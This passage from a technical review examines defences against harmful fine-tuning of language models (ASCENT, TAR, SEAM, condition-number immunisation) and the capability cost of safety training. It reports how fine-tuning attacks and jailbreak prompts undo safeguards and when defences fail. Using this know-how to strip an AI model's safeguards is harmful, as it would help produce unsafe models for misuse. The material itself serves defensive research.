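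Estimating the directions every 24 steps instead of every 16 raised the average attack success rate by between 3.6 and 4.7 points, depending on the task, and barely changed task scores. Estimating them every four steps lowered attack success slightly but also lowered each task score by about two points. Across Llama and the larger Qwen model, even estimating the directions only once lowered attack success by an average of 20.2 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while periodic estimation lowered it by 24.4. Because each new estimate also comes with another safety update, it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from more recent directions.

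The first-order predictions were fairly accurate. On HarmBench requests not used to estimate the gradient, predicted and actual changes in safety correlated at 0.92 with Llama Guard 3 as the judge and 0.84 with GPT-4o. Doubling the size of the update lowered the correlations to 0.77 and 0.68, as expected if curvature matters more over longer distances. The test covered only updates inside the estimated safety directions, so it doesn't show that ASCENT can predict the safety effect of a task update, most of which probably lies outside them.

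### Comparisons with other defences

Qi and colleagues compared ASCENT with Safe LoRA, SaLoRA, SPA and GuardSpace. SPA freezes safety-critical weights, and GuardSpace (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps task updates away from weight directions that affect the model's response to harmful prompts. None of these four methods made any model safer than it was before fine-tuning, and ASCENT's attack success rate was on average 25.9 points lower than that of the best of the four.

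But these methods are designed to preserve safety rather than add to it, so they can't be expected to score much better than the original model. GuardSpace often came close to the original model's score. After maths training, its attack success rates were 0.5 to 1.5 points higher than those of the original models. These rates were high, at 24.5% to 40.5%, while Zhang, Yang and colleagues reported only 3.6% harmful replies for Llama-2-7B after maths training, with 28.0% accuracy. The difference is probably due mainly to the test used in the ASCENT experiments, where the original models failed on 24.0% to 39.5% of the prompts even before this training.

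ASCENT's safety gains carry over to other tests. After maths training with ASCENT, another set of adversarial prompts and four automated attacks succeeded 10.5% of the time on average, compared with 44.8% for the original models. None of those prompts came from HarmBench, the source of the safety gradient. However, Qi and colleagues left out the 100 harmless examples in the JailbreakBench file they used. SafeGrad and NeuronGuard weren't tested on harmless requests that sound risky either. Any of these methods could have made models refuse too many such requests without affecting their scores on film reviews or maths.

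The most important missing baseline for ASCENT is a simple mixture of task data and refusals, with the proportion and training settings tuned as carefully as ASCENT's. SafeGrad is also missing from the comparison. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kwak, Alssum and colleagues (2025) reduced unsafe replies after fine-tuning from 16% to about 5%, with no loss of task performance, by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of steps. They needed no safety data or gradient surgery, though they counted unsafe replies by keyword matching, which can miss some. The ASCENT comparison used the same learning rate and number of steps for every method, which is fair in one sense, but the best settings may differ between methods. Vishnubhotla and colleagues instead tune each method for task accuracy before they measure safety. A harder task would show whether the tuned mixture has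 to give up accuracy that surgery can keep.

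## The capability cost of safety training

Gradient surgery during fine-tuning protects safety while a model learns something else. In safety training, the developer instead follows the safety gradient and wants the model to keep its existing abilities. If conflict between the safety and capability gradients causes much of the alignment tax, training that avoids the conflict should preserve more of those abilities.

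### Drawing a Pareto front from experiments

Researchers usually study how much capability a model loses in safety training by training many versions of it, with different methods, data mixtures or stopping times, and plotting each version's capability against its safety. A version is on the empirical Pareto front if no other version is at least as good on both measures and better on one. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026), for example, plots a front for each training method's checkpoints, so supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, have separate fronts.

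If both scores are averages over requests, joining two neighbouring points with a straight line is reasonable, because sending each request to one of the two models at random would, on average, reach any point on that line. A smooth curve that bulges above the line has no such justification.

An empirical Pareto front gives only an upper bound on the unavoidable capability loss from safety training. Suppose a model starts with a capability score of 80, and the best version anyone has trained to a safety score of 90 has a capability score of 74. Reaching that level of safety then requires losing at most six points. A better method might lose only two points, or none. Testing more methods can therefore lower the bound, but showing that some loss is unavoidable would take a proof that covers every possible method.

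Even the upper bound can be too optimistic. Picking the best of many versions favours those that scored well by luck, so the selected versions should be retested on new questions. The bound also covers only what the benchmarks measure. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, report that training after pretraining also severely damages calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A front based only on accuracy would not show that loss.

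### Choosing which attention heads to train

In *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, Cai, Wen and colleagues used conflict measured head by head to decide which attention heads safety training should change. Their method, CAST, scores every head before safety training begins. It computes a capability gradient on 500 MMLU questions and a safety gradient on 500 harmful prompts. It also disables each head in turn to see how much MMLU accuracy and the refusal rate change. The conflict score is

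C = ½(1 − cos φ) × exp(r_c − r_s)

where φ is the angle between the head's two gradients. The numbers r_c and r_s are the head's percentile ranks, from 0 to 1, for its effect on MMLU accuracy and on refusals. A head with a cosine of −0.2 and ranks of 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.6 × 2.23, or about 1.3. A head with perpendicular gradients and equal ranks scores 0.5, so the absence of conflict doesn't bring the score to zero. (The published averages for the exponential factor are above 1 in every quarter of the heads, though the formula should put many heads below 1. The code may therefore differ from the formula.)

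When Cai and colleagues sorted the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by the gradient term of their scores alone, the four quarters had average cosines of about −0.26, −0.04, 0.10 and 0.34. The average over all heads was about 0.04, close to the 0.02 that Yi and colleagues found between safety and harmless task gradients. Qwen and Mistral models gave similar results. Gradients can therefore be nearly perpendicular overall while clearly conflicting in some heads, though sorting noisy measurements would also produce part of this spread.

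To test whether the score predicts the tax, Cai and colleagues divided the heads into four equal groups by conflict score. They trained one group at a time on the same 10,000 examples, half harmful and half harmless, and froze everything else. They applied LoRA to the query weights, which control what each head looks for in the text. Because each group has the same number of trainable weights, differences in the results should come from which heads were trained. The table shows the results for Llama, averaged over four capability tests and three safety tests.

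| Heads trained | Capability | Safety | Capability points lost per safety point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 | 67.2 | |
| All | 36.8 | 90.6 | 1.25 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 | 94.4 | 0.30 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 | 91.8 | 0.41 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 | 92.6 | 0.19 |

Training all the heads lowered capability by 29.3 points and raised safety by 23.4, a loss of 1.25 capability points per safety point gained. Training the lowest-conflict heads lost the least capability per safety point, at 0.30, but training the random heads reached a higher safety score. Choosing the random heads over the lowest-conflict ones gains another 1.8 safety points and loses another 3.5 capability points, or nearly two capability points per extra safety point. That is a poor rate compared with 0.30, but a developer who badly needs the extra safety might accept it.

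Contrary to what Cai and colleagues write, their tables show that the lowest-conflict heads do not dominate the front in all three models. On Qwen, training all heads gave a higher safety score than training the lowest-conflict heads (88.7 against 81.5) but a lower capability score (49.9 against 73.3). The pattern was the same on Mistral, for both safety (73.0 against 65.1) and capability (26.1 against 32.5). Training all heads is therefore on the front for both models, and training random heads is also on it for Mistral.

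### How well conflict predicts the cost

Across the four groups, the average conflict score correlated with the later cost per safety point at 0.95 on Llama, 0.73 on Qwen and 0.95 on Mistral. With only four groups, if the score and the cost were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation of at least 0.73 in either direction would occur 27% of the time, and one of at least 0.95 would occur 5% of the time. On Qwen, the costs from the highest-conflict group to the lowest were 1.10, 1.25, 1.01 and 0.15, so only the lowest-conflict group stands out.

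The angle alone correlated less well with the overall drop in capability, at 0.96, 0.62 and 0.77. When the drop was measured only on MMLU, which was also the source of the capability gradient, the angle's correlations were −0.13, 0.52 and 0.67, while the combined score's were at least 0.94 on every model. How much the model depends on a head seems to matter, as well as whether the head's gradients conflict.

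The ranking also depends on the data used to score the heads. Cai and colleagues repeated the scoring with 100 MMLU questions and call the result robust. The Llama results support this, but on Qwen the highest-conflict group now lost 0.11 capability points per safety point gained and the lowest-conflict group lost 0.12. When they scored heads on maths problems instead, the third group did best on Llama and the second did best on Qwen. They suggest that disabling one head at a time underestimates its role in reasoning, because other heads can compensate.

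Conflict also poorly explains the worst result in the Llama table. Training the three highest-conflict groups together left capability at 57.8 and safety at 94.7. Adding the lowest-conflict group, which should have done the least harm if conflict were the cause, lowered capability to 36.8. Most of the drop was in maths, where accuracy on GSM8K fell from 73.2% to 20.8%. In the published examples, the fully trained model gives a bare number instead of working through the problem, and it refuses a harmless question about babysitting pay. Much of the capability loss may therefore come from the model no longer writing out its steps.

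Most of the loss was avoidable, whatever its cause. Training all of Llama's heads with PCGrad gave a capability score of 59.7 and a safety score of 89.8. Training only the lowest-conflict heads with PCGrad gave scores of 64.8 and 89.7. With the same model and safety data, the measured capability loss at a safety score of about 90 fell from 29 points to 6 and then to 1.

### Projecting safety updates away from capabilities

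PCGrad changes a safety gradient only when it conflicts with the capability gradient. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, use a stricter rule, which they call orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment (OGPSA). They compute one capability gradient on 200 examples of helpful answers and another on 200 examples of truthful ones. They turn these into perpendicular directions of length 1, the columns of a matrix U, and change each safety gradient g to

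g′ = g − U(Uᵀg)

Among the directions that leave both capability losses unchanged to first order, g′ lowers the safety loss fastest. The rule removes helpful overlap as well as conflict, so a safety step that would have improved a capability no longer does so. Because the capability gradients change with the weights, Sun and colleagues recompute them every 30 steps in supervised fine-tuning and every 5 steps in DPO.

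The researchers trained two chat models on 10,000 safety examples, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with DPO. The table gives unweighted averages of the models' published scores on four safety tests and six capability tests.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: safety | Llama-3.1-8B: capability | Qwen2.5-7B: safety | Qwen2.5-7B: capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 49.3 | 55.8 | 56.9 |
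| Safety data | 79.7 | 43.1 | 88.4 | 51.8 |
| Safety data, with LoRA | 80.1 | 32.8 | 89.2 | 42.9 |
| Safety data and 10,000 general examples | 69.2 | 48.0 | 73.7 | 54.1 |
| Safety data, with OGPSA | 80.0 | 47.9 | 87.8 | 55.0 |

OGPSA reduced the capability loss from 6.3 points to 1.4 on Llama and from 5.1 to 1.9 on Qwen, with almost no change in average safety, but individual safety scores did change. On Llama, refusals of toxic prompts from real conversations fell from 59.4% to 45.8%, while refusals of requests involving stereotypes rose from 72.6% to 88.1%.

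Sun and colleagues instead emphasise the average percentage change across all ten tests, which OGPSA raised from 34.0% to 42.7% on Qwen and from 19.7% to 33.0% on Llama. This is weaker evidence for the method than the plain averages, because it gives great weight to tests with very low starting scores. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, Qwen's accuracy was 0.5% after ordinary safety training and 3.0% with OGPSA, which accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points gained. Without SimpleQA, Llama's average change would be lower with OGPSA (28.6%) than with ordinary training (31.4%).

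The evidence is less clear about which abilities the projection protects. When Sun and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 maths problems, SimpleQA accuracy after supervised fine-tuning was 3.4%, compared with 3.6% with the usual sets and 0.8% without the projection. Maths problems contain few of the facts that SimpleQA tests, so the projection may preserve something common to all ordinary answers, such as a tendency to answer at all. The safety tests left out harmless requests that sound risky.

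The comparison with general examples is also incomplete, because it tested only one mixture, with equal parts safety and general data. Other proportions would give different trade-offs between safety and capability, and some might come close to OGPSA, but they would probably take longer to train. Supervised fine-tuning took 1 hour 49 minutes on safety data alone, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 4 hours 5 minutes with the added general data.

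Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the model's activations rather than its losses. Their method, NSPO, runs the original model on 1,000 examples of common sense, maths and code and records the inputs to each weight matrix as the columns of a matrix K. It then restricts each change Δ in the weights so that

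ΔK = 0

The layer then gives the same outputs as before on those examples. If this holds in every layer, the whole model's outputs on them also stay the same, however far the weights move. Unlike NSPO's guarantee, OGPSA's covers only small steps, so curvature can undermine it. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* uses the same idea with the roles of safety and capability swapped.

In practice the condition holds only approximately. The examples contain many more tokens than a layer has input dimensions, so they use almost every direction at least slightly. NSPO therefore treats directions with very little activation as unused. Adam's rescaling would also break the condition.

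Niu and colleagues trained two models by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a model that classifies answers as safe or unsafe. Averaged over seven safety tests, NSPO lowered the attack success rate from 7.7% to 3.1% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 10.7% to 3.2% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Average capability fell from 43.6 to 43.0 for Llama and rose from 58.9 to 59.1 for Qwen. DPO on the safety labels alone reduced Llama's attack success rate to 4.3%, but its average capability fell to 38.9.

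These models already refused most of the harmful requests, so they had less room to become safer than the models in the experiments by Cai and Sun. NSPO also didn't remove the trade-off completely. Using more general examples to build K preserved capability better but made the model less safe, because fewer directions remained free. Raising the threshold for "very little activation" had the opposite effect. Another method, BFPO, which also trains on general data, left Llama with a capability score of 44.2 and an attack success rate of 6.7%, so neither method was better on both measures for that model.

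### The safety tax on reasoning models

Safety training can be especially damaging to the capabilities of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a Qwen chat model that other researchers had trained on worked reasoning. They fine-tuned all its weights for five passes on 1,000 safety examples. They used two datasets. DirectRefusal pairs harmful questions with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal, while SafeChain contains long chains of thought about harmful questions.

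| Model | Average on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal removed nearly all harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. The model lost 0.52 reasoning points for each point of safety gained, compared with 0.24 for SafeChain. SafeChain did worse on another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, where accuracy on hard science questions fell from 49.5% to 41.4% and harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. Since safety did not improve, the drop in accuracy can't be explained as a tradeoff for safety.

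Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But they tested only two datasets and one training recipe, so their results give only an upper bound on the unavoidable loss of reasoning ability, and later work soon lowered it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used the same DirectRefusal data on three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Training all the weights damaged reasoning, as before. LoRA of rank 1, the smallest possible rank, made the models about as safe and left their reasoning close to its original level, with slight drops in some tests and improvements in others.

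This result rules out the explanation that short reasoning in the safety data is enough to ruin a model's reasoning. Xue and Mirzasoleiman think safety requires changing the weights in only a few directions, while full training also changes them in many directions that reasoning depends on. LoRA may also have worked because it moved the weights less. Testing full training at several lower learning rates would help separate these two explanations.

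LoRA doesn't always prevent safety training from reducing capability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that it failed to do so in a model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason. Their analysis of a linear model predicts that when the LoRA rank is higher than the safety task needs, the extra rank causes a loss proportional to the excess divided by the number of dimensions that the original ability uses. Abilities that use many dimensions should therefore lose less. LoRA can also make the loss larger. In Sun and colleagues' experiments on chat models, safety training lowered Llama's capability score by 16.6 points with LoRA, compared with 6.3 without it. Cai and colleagues also got their worst result with LoRA.

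Other attempts to reduce the safety tax change the safety data or the training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including a method that freezes the weights most important for reasoning and a study in which safety data with shorter reasoning gave a better trade-off. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) first teaches the model to reason about safety, then uses reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that such methods reduce the tax but a slight loss of capability remains.

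The tax, as *SAVeR$^2$* defines it, includes any loss that harmless data in the same format would also have caused. Training a second copy of the model on harmless questions with equally short reasoning would show how much of the loss comes from the refusals.

### Whether some cost is unavoidable

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse a developer who minimises the task loss plus λ times the loss on safety data. They assume that the model is flexible enough to learn the ideal answers to both. The task loss then exceeds its minimum by at most

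λ × Σ p(x) KL(x)

where the sum runs over prompts x that appear in both datasets, p(x) is the prompt's share of the safety data, and KL(x) measures how much the two datasets disagree about the answer. If a tenth of the safety prompts also appear in the task data, the average disagreement on them is 2 and λ is 1, the excess is at most 0.2. If the datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero for any λ.

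These theorems give only an upper bound on the capability loss, so they don't establish the fundamental trade-off that the title suggests. Only a lower bound could show that some loss must occur. If anything, the result is encouraging, because refusals of harmful requests and answers to maths problems rarely involve the same prompt. When prompts don't overlap, any capability loss would come from incomplete training or poor generalisation to new prompts, as it would in networks wide enough to fit every task.

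Chen, Shen and colleagues also analyse training that keeps the weights within a fixed distance of the safe model. Their bound on the task loss for this case can't hold when the permitted distance is very small, because it implies an improvement even when the weights can't move. In their experiments with Llama-2-7B, the distance limit prevented more learning than the safety penalty did. But the "safety" data consisted of general instructions answered by GPT-4, so the experiments mainly measured interference between two ordinary datasets. The code data, which had little in common with the general instructions, interfered least.

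Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, does derive an exact front, in a simplified model where safety and capability are each a single direction in the model's activations. If training can move the activations a distance of at most B, and φ is the angle between the two directions, the greatest safety gain S for a capability change C is

S = C cos φ + sin φ √(B² − C²)

If the cosine is −0.6 and B is 1, the largest possible safety gain is 1, and it reduces capability by 0.6. But a gain of 0.8 is possible with no capability loss, so the last fifth of the safety gain causes the entire loss. A developer who accepts slightly less than the maximum safety gain could avoid most of the capability loss, even when the directions clearly conflict.

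Young also defines a tax rate, which for one capability is the squared cosine. Squaring drops the sign, so cosines of 0.6 and −0.6 both give a rate of 0.36, even though at 0.6 maximum safety would raise capability by 0.6. The sign matters because safety and capability goals can overlap. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) reports moderate positive cosines between the weight changes that make a model more helpful and those that make it less harmful, and only a minimal trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

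Young splits the tax rate into two parts. One comes from real overlap between safety and other capabilities, and the other arises because a model has to fit many unrelated features into limited space. The second part is about m/d for m unrelated capabilities in d dimensions, so it should shrink as models get wider. A tax that stays constant as models grow would suggest real overlap. Young presents this as a prediction to test.

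In Sun and colleagues' experiments, ordinary supervised safety training lowered scores on an instruction-following test by 5.4 points in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 points at 3 billion and 7.0 points at 7 billion. The loss showed no sign of shrinking with size, but this is only a rough first comparison, because the smallest model started with much less ability and the three models gained different amounts of safety. OGPSA reduced the loss in the two larger models and turned it into a gain of 1.3 points in the smallest.

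## Training that makes harmful fine-tuning fail

Gradient surgery such as SafeGrad, from Yi and colleagues, no longer helps once a model's weights are public, because anyone who downloads them can leave it out. But the developer still chooses the weights from which all later training starts. Those weights determine the harmful gradient at the first step, the angle it makes with other gradients, and how sharply the harmful loss curves nearby. The developer can therefore look for a starting point from which harmful training goes badly and benign training goes well. Such a point can exist only if harmful and benign data give different gradients somewhere, because identical gradients everywhere would produce the same model. Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and maths updates overlap, which suggests that such a point could be difficult to find.

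### Simulated attacks in TAR

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, the method used to harden the Llama model that Hossain and colleagues tested. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues used TAR mainly to stop Llama-3-8B-Instruct from relearning hazardous knowledge about biology, chemistry and hacking. They measured this knowledge indirectly with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about related expert topics rather than the hazardous facts.

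The first of TAR's two stages makes the knowledge unavailable in ordinary use. It trains the model so that its activations on hazardous text point towards fixed random vectors, while its predictions on ordinary text stay accurate. This stage gives little protection against fine-tuning. Accuracy on the biology questions was 27.3% after this stage, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but averaged 61.6% after fine-tuning attacks.

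The second stage trains against simulated attacks. In each of 750 rounds, TAR does the following:

1. It fine-tunes the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points along that run, it computes the gradient of a tamper-resistance loss on hazardous text that the simulated attacker did not train on.
3. It returns to the weights from before the attack and computes the gradient of a retention loss on ordinary text.
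4. It updates those weights with a weighted sum of the two gradients.

The update is

θ_new = θ − η(λ_TR g_TR + λ_retain g_retain)

where the two λ's set the balance between resistance and capability. An exact version of g_TR would have to trace how every step of the simulated attack depends on the starting weights, which takes too much computation for a large model. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift s. It lowers the tamper-resistance loss at θ + s as though s would stay the same when θ changes.

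The retention loss combines the usual language-model loss on ordinary text with the squared distance between the model's activations on that text and those it had at the end of the first stage.

The choice of tamper-resistance loss mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's own loss, it rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell back. They had more success maximising entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A model that spreads it perfectly evenly over Llama 3's roughly 128,000 tokens has a loss of about 11.8 on any text, and an attacker can't lower that loss much while the predictions stay nearly even. In five repeats of one attack, the loss stayed on a high plateau for 500 steps, nearly eight times the length of the simulated runs, after which the results varied.

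### What TAR costs

The table shows accuracy in per cent. General knowledge means MMLU without the subjects related to the hazardous topic. The last column is the average over at least 24 fine-tuning attacks.

| Hazardous topic | General knowledge, original model | General knowledge, TAR | Hazardous knowledge, original model | Hazardous knowledge, TAR | Hazardous knowledge, TAR after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
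| Biology | 67.3 | 54.7 | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
| Chemistry | 68.2 | 56.5 | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 |
| Hacking | 68.2 | 60.7 | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 |

TAR lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. Four other methods lowered them by only one or two points, but after the attacks, models trained with those methods scored 61% to 66% on the biology questions, nearly as high as the original model.

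Much of TAR's loss of general knowledge in the biology experiment came with a small final gain in protection. With λ_TR set to 1, the model scored 62.5% on general knowledge and 39.9% on hazardous knowledge after attacks, which were 4.8 and 30.6 points lower than the original model's scores. Raising λ_TR to 4, the setting in the table, lowered general knowledge by another 7.8 points but hazardous knowledge after attacks by only another 4.7.

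TAR was less successful at protecting refusals. The average success rate of jailbreak prompts after five fine-tuning attacks was 63.9%, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama model. TAR also lowered the model's conversation quality score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10. Refusals might be harder to protect because refusing is easier to unlearn than technical knowledge is to relearn, but the two experiments also used different tamper-resistance losses and numbers of rounds.

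To test whether TAR models can still learn harmless material, Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned two of them on economics texts. In the model protected against hazardous biology, accuracy on economics questions rose from 59.7% to 64.7%, while hazardous knowledge rose from 28.1% to 30.1%. In the model protected against hazardous chemistry, economics accuracy rose from 58.6% to 62.8%, while hazardous knowledge fell from 28.4% to 27.5%.

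So a TAR model can still learn, but it is harder to tell whether it learns as well as an unprotected model, because the published comparison doesn't include one trained on the same texts. TAR had also lowered general knowledge considerably, so some of the five-point gain may come from recovering economics the model knew before TAR. The training also used a low learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate TAR itself used.

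### Opposed gradients in SEAM

TAR tries to keep harmful training from making progress. SEAM, from Wang and colleagues, lets it make progress but at the expense of everything else the model can do. Its loss is

L = L_unlearn + αL_refuse + βL_oppose

with α = 1 and β = 0.01 by default. Wang and colleagues compute it from 4,000 harmful questions with harmful answers, refusals that GPT-4o wrote for the same questions, and 4,000 examples from Alpaca.

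**The opposition term** is the cosine between the harmful gradient and the gradient on Alpaca, which serves as a capability gradient. When this cosine is negative, harmful training raises the general loss. To first order, benign training should likewise raise the harmful loss, so a legitimate user would strengthen the safeguard by fine-tuning the model normally.

The unlearning term raises the loss on harmful answers. An attacker then needs more fine-tuning steps to get useful harmful answers, and each extra step damages the model further. Wang and colleagues take the logarithm of this loss, so that the term raises the loss less strongly as it grows and doesn't ruin the model before release.

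**The refusal term** trains the model to refuse the harmful questions. Wang and colleagues call it a utility-preservation loss, although it contains no ordinary tasks. They report that it preserved general ability better than training on benign examples, and that without it the model's general scores fell almost to chance. They think refusals stabilise the model's internal representation of harmful prompts while the unlearning term pushes against it.

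The opposition term is the hard one to train. Lowering a cosine between two gradients requires knowing how each gradient changes as the weights move, and that information is in the Hessian, which for 7 billion weights would have 49 billion billion entries. The gradient of the cosine is

H_h d_h / |g_h| + H_c d_c / |g_c|

where g_h and g_c are the harmful and capability gradients and H_h and H_c are the Hessians of the two losses. The vector d_h is the part of g_c's direction that is at right angles to g_h, and d_c is the part of g_h's direction at right angles to g_c.

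The formula needs only the product of each Hessian with one vector, and SEAM estimates that product from two ordinary gradients:

Hd ≈ (g(θ + εd) − g(θ)) / ε

For example, the loss 1.5x² has gradient 3x, which is 3 at x = 1 and 3.003 at x = 1.001. Dividing the difference by 0.001 gives the curvature, 3. Wang and colleagues proved that the error of their estimate shrinks in proportion to ε, but when ε is very small, the two gradients are so similar that their computed difference is mostly rounding error. They used 0.001. Values of 0.000001, or of 0.01 and above, either damaged the model before any attack or weakened the effect. Including the opposition term roughly tripled the training time.

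### How SEAM models respond to training

The next table gives scores for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Harmfulness is a classifier's average score for replies to harmful questions, and the general score is an average over four multiple-choice tests. The remaining rows show performance after benign fine-tuning.

| Test | Original model (%) | SEAM (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| General score | 51.6 | 50.8 |
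| Film reviews | 94.0 | 94.4 |
| News topics | 90.0 | 89.7 |
| Maths word problems | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| Open-ended instructions | 40.4 | 43.7 |
| Maths and logic questions | 44.7 | 43.3 |
| Medical questions | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| Law and politics questions | 52.8 | 53.5 |

These losses are small, and some of the differences are probably noise. SEAM lowered the general score more in newer models, by 0.8 points in Qwen2.5 3B, 2.6 in Qwen2.5 7B, 3.8 in Llama-3.2 3B and 6.3 in Llama-3.1 8B. Harmfulness scores in those four models fell from 26.4–37.9% before SEAM to 6.0–6.9% after it, so part of the loss may be the ordinary alignment tax. The benign fine-tuning scores are all for Llama-2, so it is uncertain how well the models with the larger losses can still be fine-tuned.

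Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama-2 on 1,000 harmful examples at several intensities. The table gives averages over 20 repeats.

| Attack | Harmfulness, original model | General score, original model | Harmfulness, SEAM | General score, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| Moderate | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| Strong | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
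| Strongest | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

Under weak attacks, the SEAM model mostly kept refusing and lost some general ability. Under strong ones, it scored about as well as guessing and produced strings of disconnected words. According to Wang and colleagues, models protected by TAR and four other defences also resisted the weakest attack, but most became much more harmful under stronger ones while keeping their general ability, which is the outcome an attacker wants. SEAM had the lowest harmfulness of all.

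The opposition term seems to cause the collapse. Without it, general scores barely moved under attack. With β reduced to 0.0001, a strong attack produced a model that was harmful (67.5%) and still capable (general score 47.3%). With β at 0.001, the same attack left harmfulness at zero and the general score at 25.1%.

There is less direct evidence that the gradients are opposed. Wang and colleagues plot harmful and benign gradients in two dimensions and find the two groups more than 90 degrees apart. But the plot leaves out the direction in which the gradients vary most, because the two groups already differ along it in the original model. Two vectors can be less than 90 degrees apart even when their projections onto a plane are more than 90 degrees apart. The cosine between the harmful and benign gradients over all the weights, before and after SEAM, would be more informative.

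Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful if harmfulness exceeds 10% while the general score stays above 30%. By this standard, none of their main attacks on Llama-2 succeeded, but some attacks on newer models did. Llama-3.2 3B reached 17.5% harmfulness with a general score of 40.4% in one test, and Llama-3.1 8B reached 12.6% with 35.5% in another. Both models lost a lot of ability, and the defence still kept their harmfulness far below the 75% to 80% of unprotected models.

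### Badly conditioned harmful tasks

A developer can also try to make harmful training slow. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (Zheng, Bai and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on the condition number, which is the largest singular value of a loss's Hessian divided by the smallest. For example, the loss 50x² + ½y² has curvature 100 along x and 1 along y, so its condition number is 100. Gradient descent diverges along x unless the learning rate is below 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.01, x reaches its minimum in one step, but y shrinks by only 1% per step and needs about 460 steps to fall by 99%. If both curvatures were 1, a single step could reach the minimum.

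Zheng and colleagues analyse a simple case in which a fixed linear layer θ transforms the inputs and the attacker trains only a second linear layer on top. For inputs X, the Hessian is θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX describes how the inputs vary. They call a model immunised if θ makes the harmful task's condition number much larger, doesn't increase the original task's condition number, and preserves performance on that task. Their method adds two terms to the original task's loss, one that raises the harmful task's condition number and one that lowers the original task's.

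Suppose the inputs have two features and K is diagonal, with entries 9 and 1 for the useful task and 1 and 9 for the harmful task. Both condition numbers are 9. If θ multiplies the second feature by 3, the entries become 9 and 9 for the useful task and 1 and 81 for the harmful task, so the useful task's condition number falls to 1 and the harmful task's rises to 81. If the two tasks had the same K, every θ would give them the same condition number, and immunisation would be impossible. Zheng and colleagues show more generally that no θ can fully achieve both aims when the inputs of the two tasks vary most and least along the same directions.

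This kind of immunisation only delays an attacker. In this example, stretching a feature destroys no information, so an attacker who trained for long enough would still get the same final result.

The experiments used regression and image classification, with ordinary tasks as substitutes for harmful ones. On house sales data, the useful task was to predict plot size and the "harmful" task was to predict price. The condition number for the "harmful" task rose to 18.9 times its original value, while the one for the useful task fell to about a twentieth. The method also worked for all 90 pairs of handwritten digits.

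On larger image models, immunising against a car-recognition task multiplied the harmful condition number by 2.4 in ResNet18 and 7.9 in ViT. Accuracy on ImageNet, the original task, fell from 68.2% to 62.4% in ResNet18 but rose from 81.8% to 82.8% in ViT. Immunisation itself may not have caused the drop in ResNet18. An older method that failed to immunise the same network lowered its accuracy to 63.6%, which suggests that any further training with these settings would have done similar damage. Zheng and colleagues require good conditioning only for the original task, so their results give little evidence about how easily the model could learn a new legitimate task.

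*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* extends the idea to language models with a method called BECON, and points out that a high condition number isn't enough. In the example above, starting from x = 1 and y = 0.1, the first step removes more than 99.9% of the loss despite the condition number of 100, because nearly all the loss lies along the steep direction. BECON therefore also tries to put the released model on a plateau of the harmful loss, where the gradient is small. It takes a trial step of fixed length down the harmful gradient and trains the model so that this step reduces the harmful loss as little as possible.

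BECON influences the condition number without computing the Hessian by splitting each batch of harmful examples into groups, then lengthening the longest group gradient and shortening the shortest. Lengthening a gradient works against the plateau, so the two aims partly conflict. They still worked better together in a test that fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on maths data with 20% harmful examples. The harmful score was 23.9% with ordinary safety training, 20.1% with only the condition-number terms added, 10.4% with only the plateau term added, and 3.7% with both.

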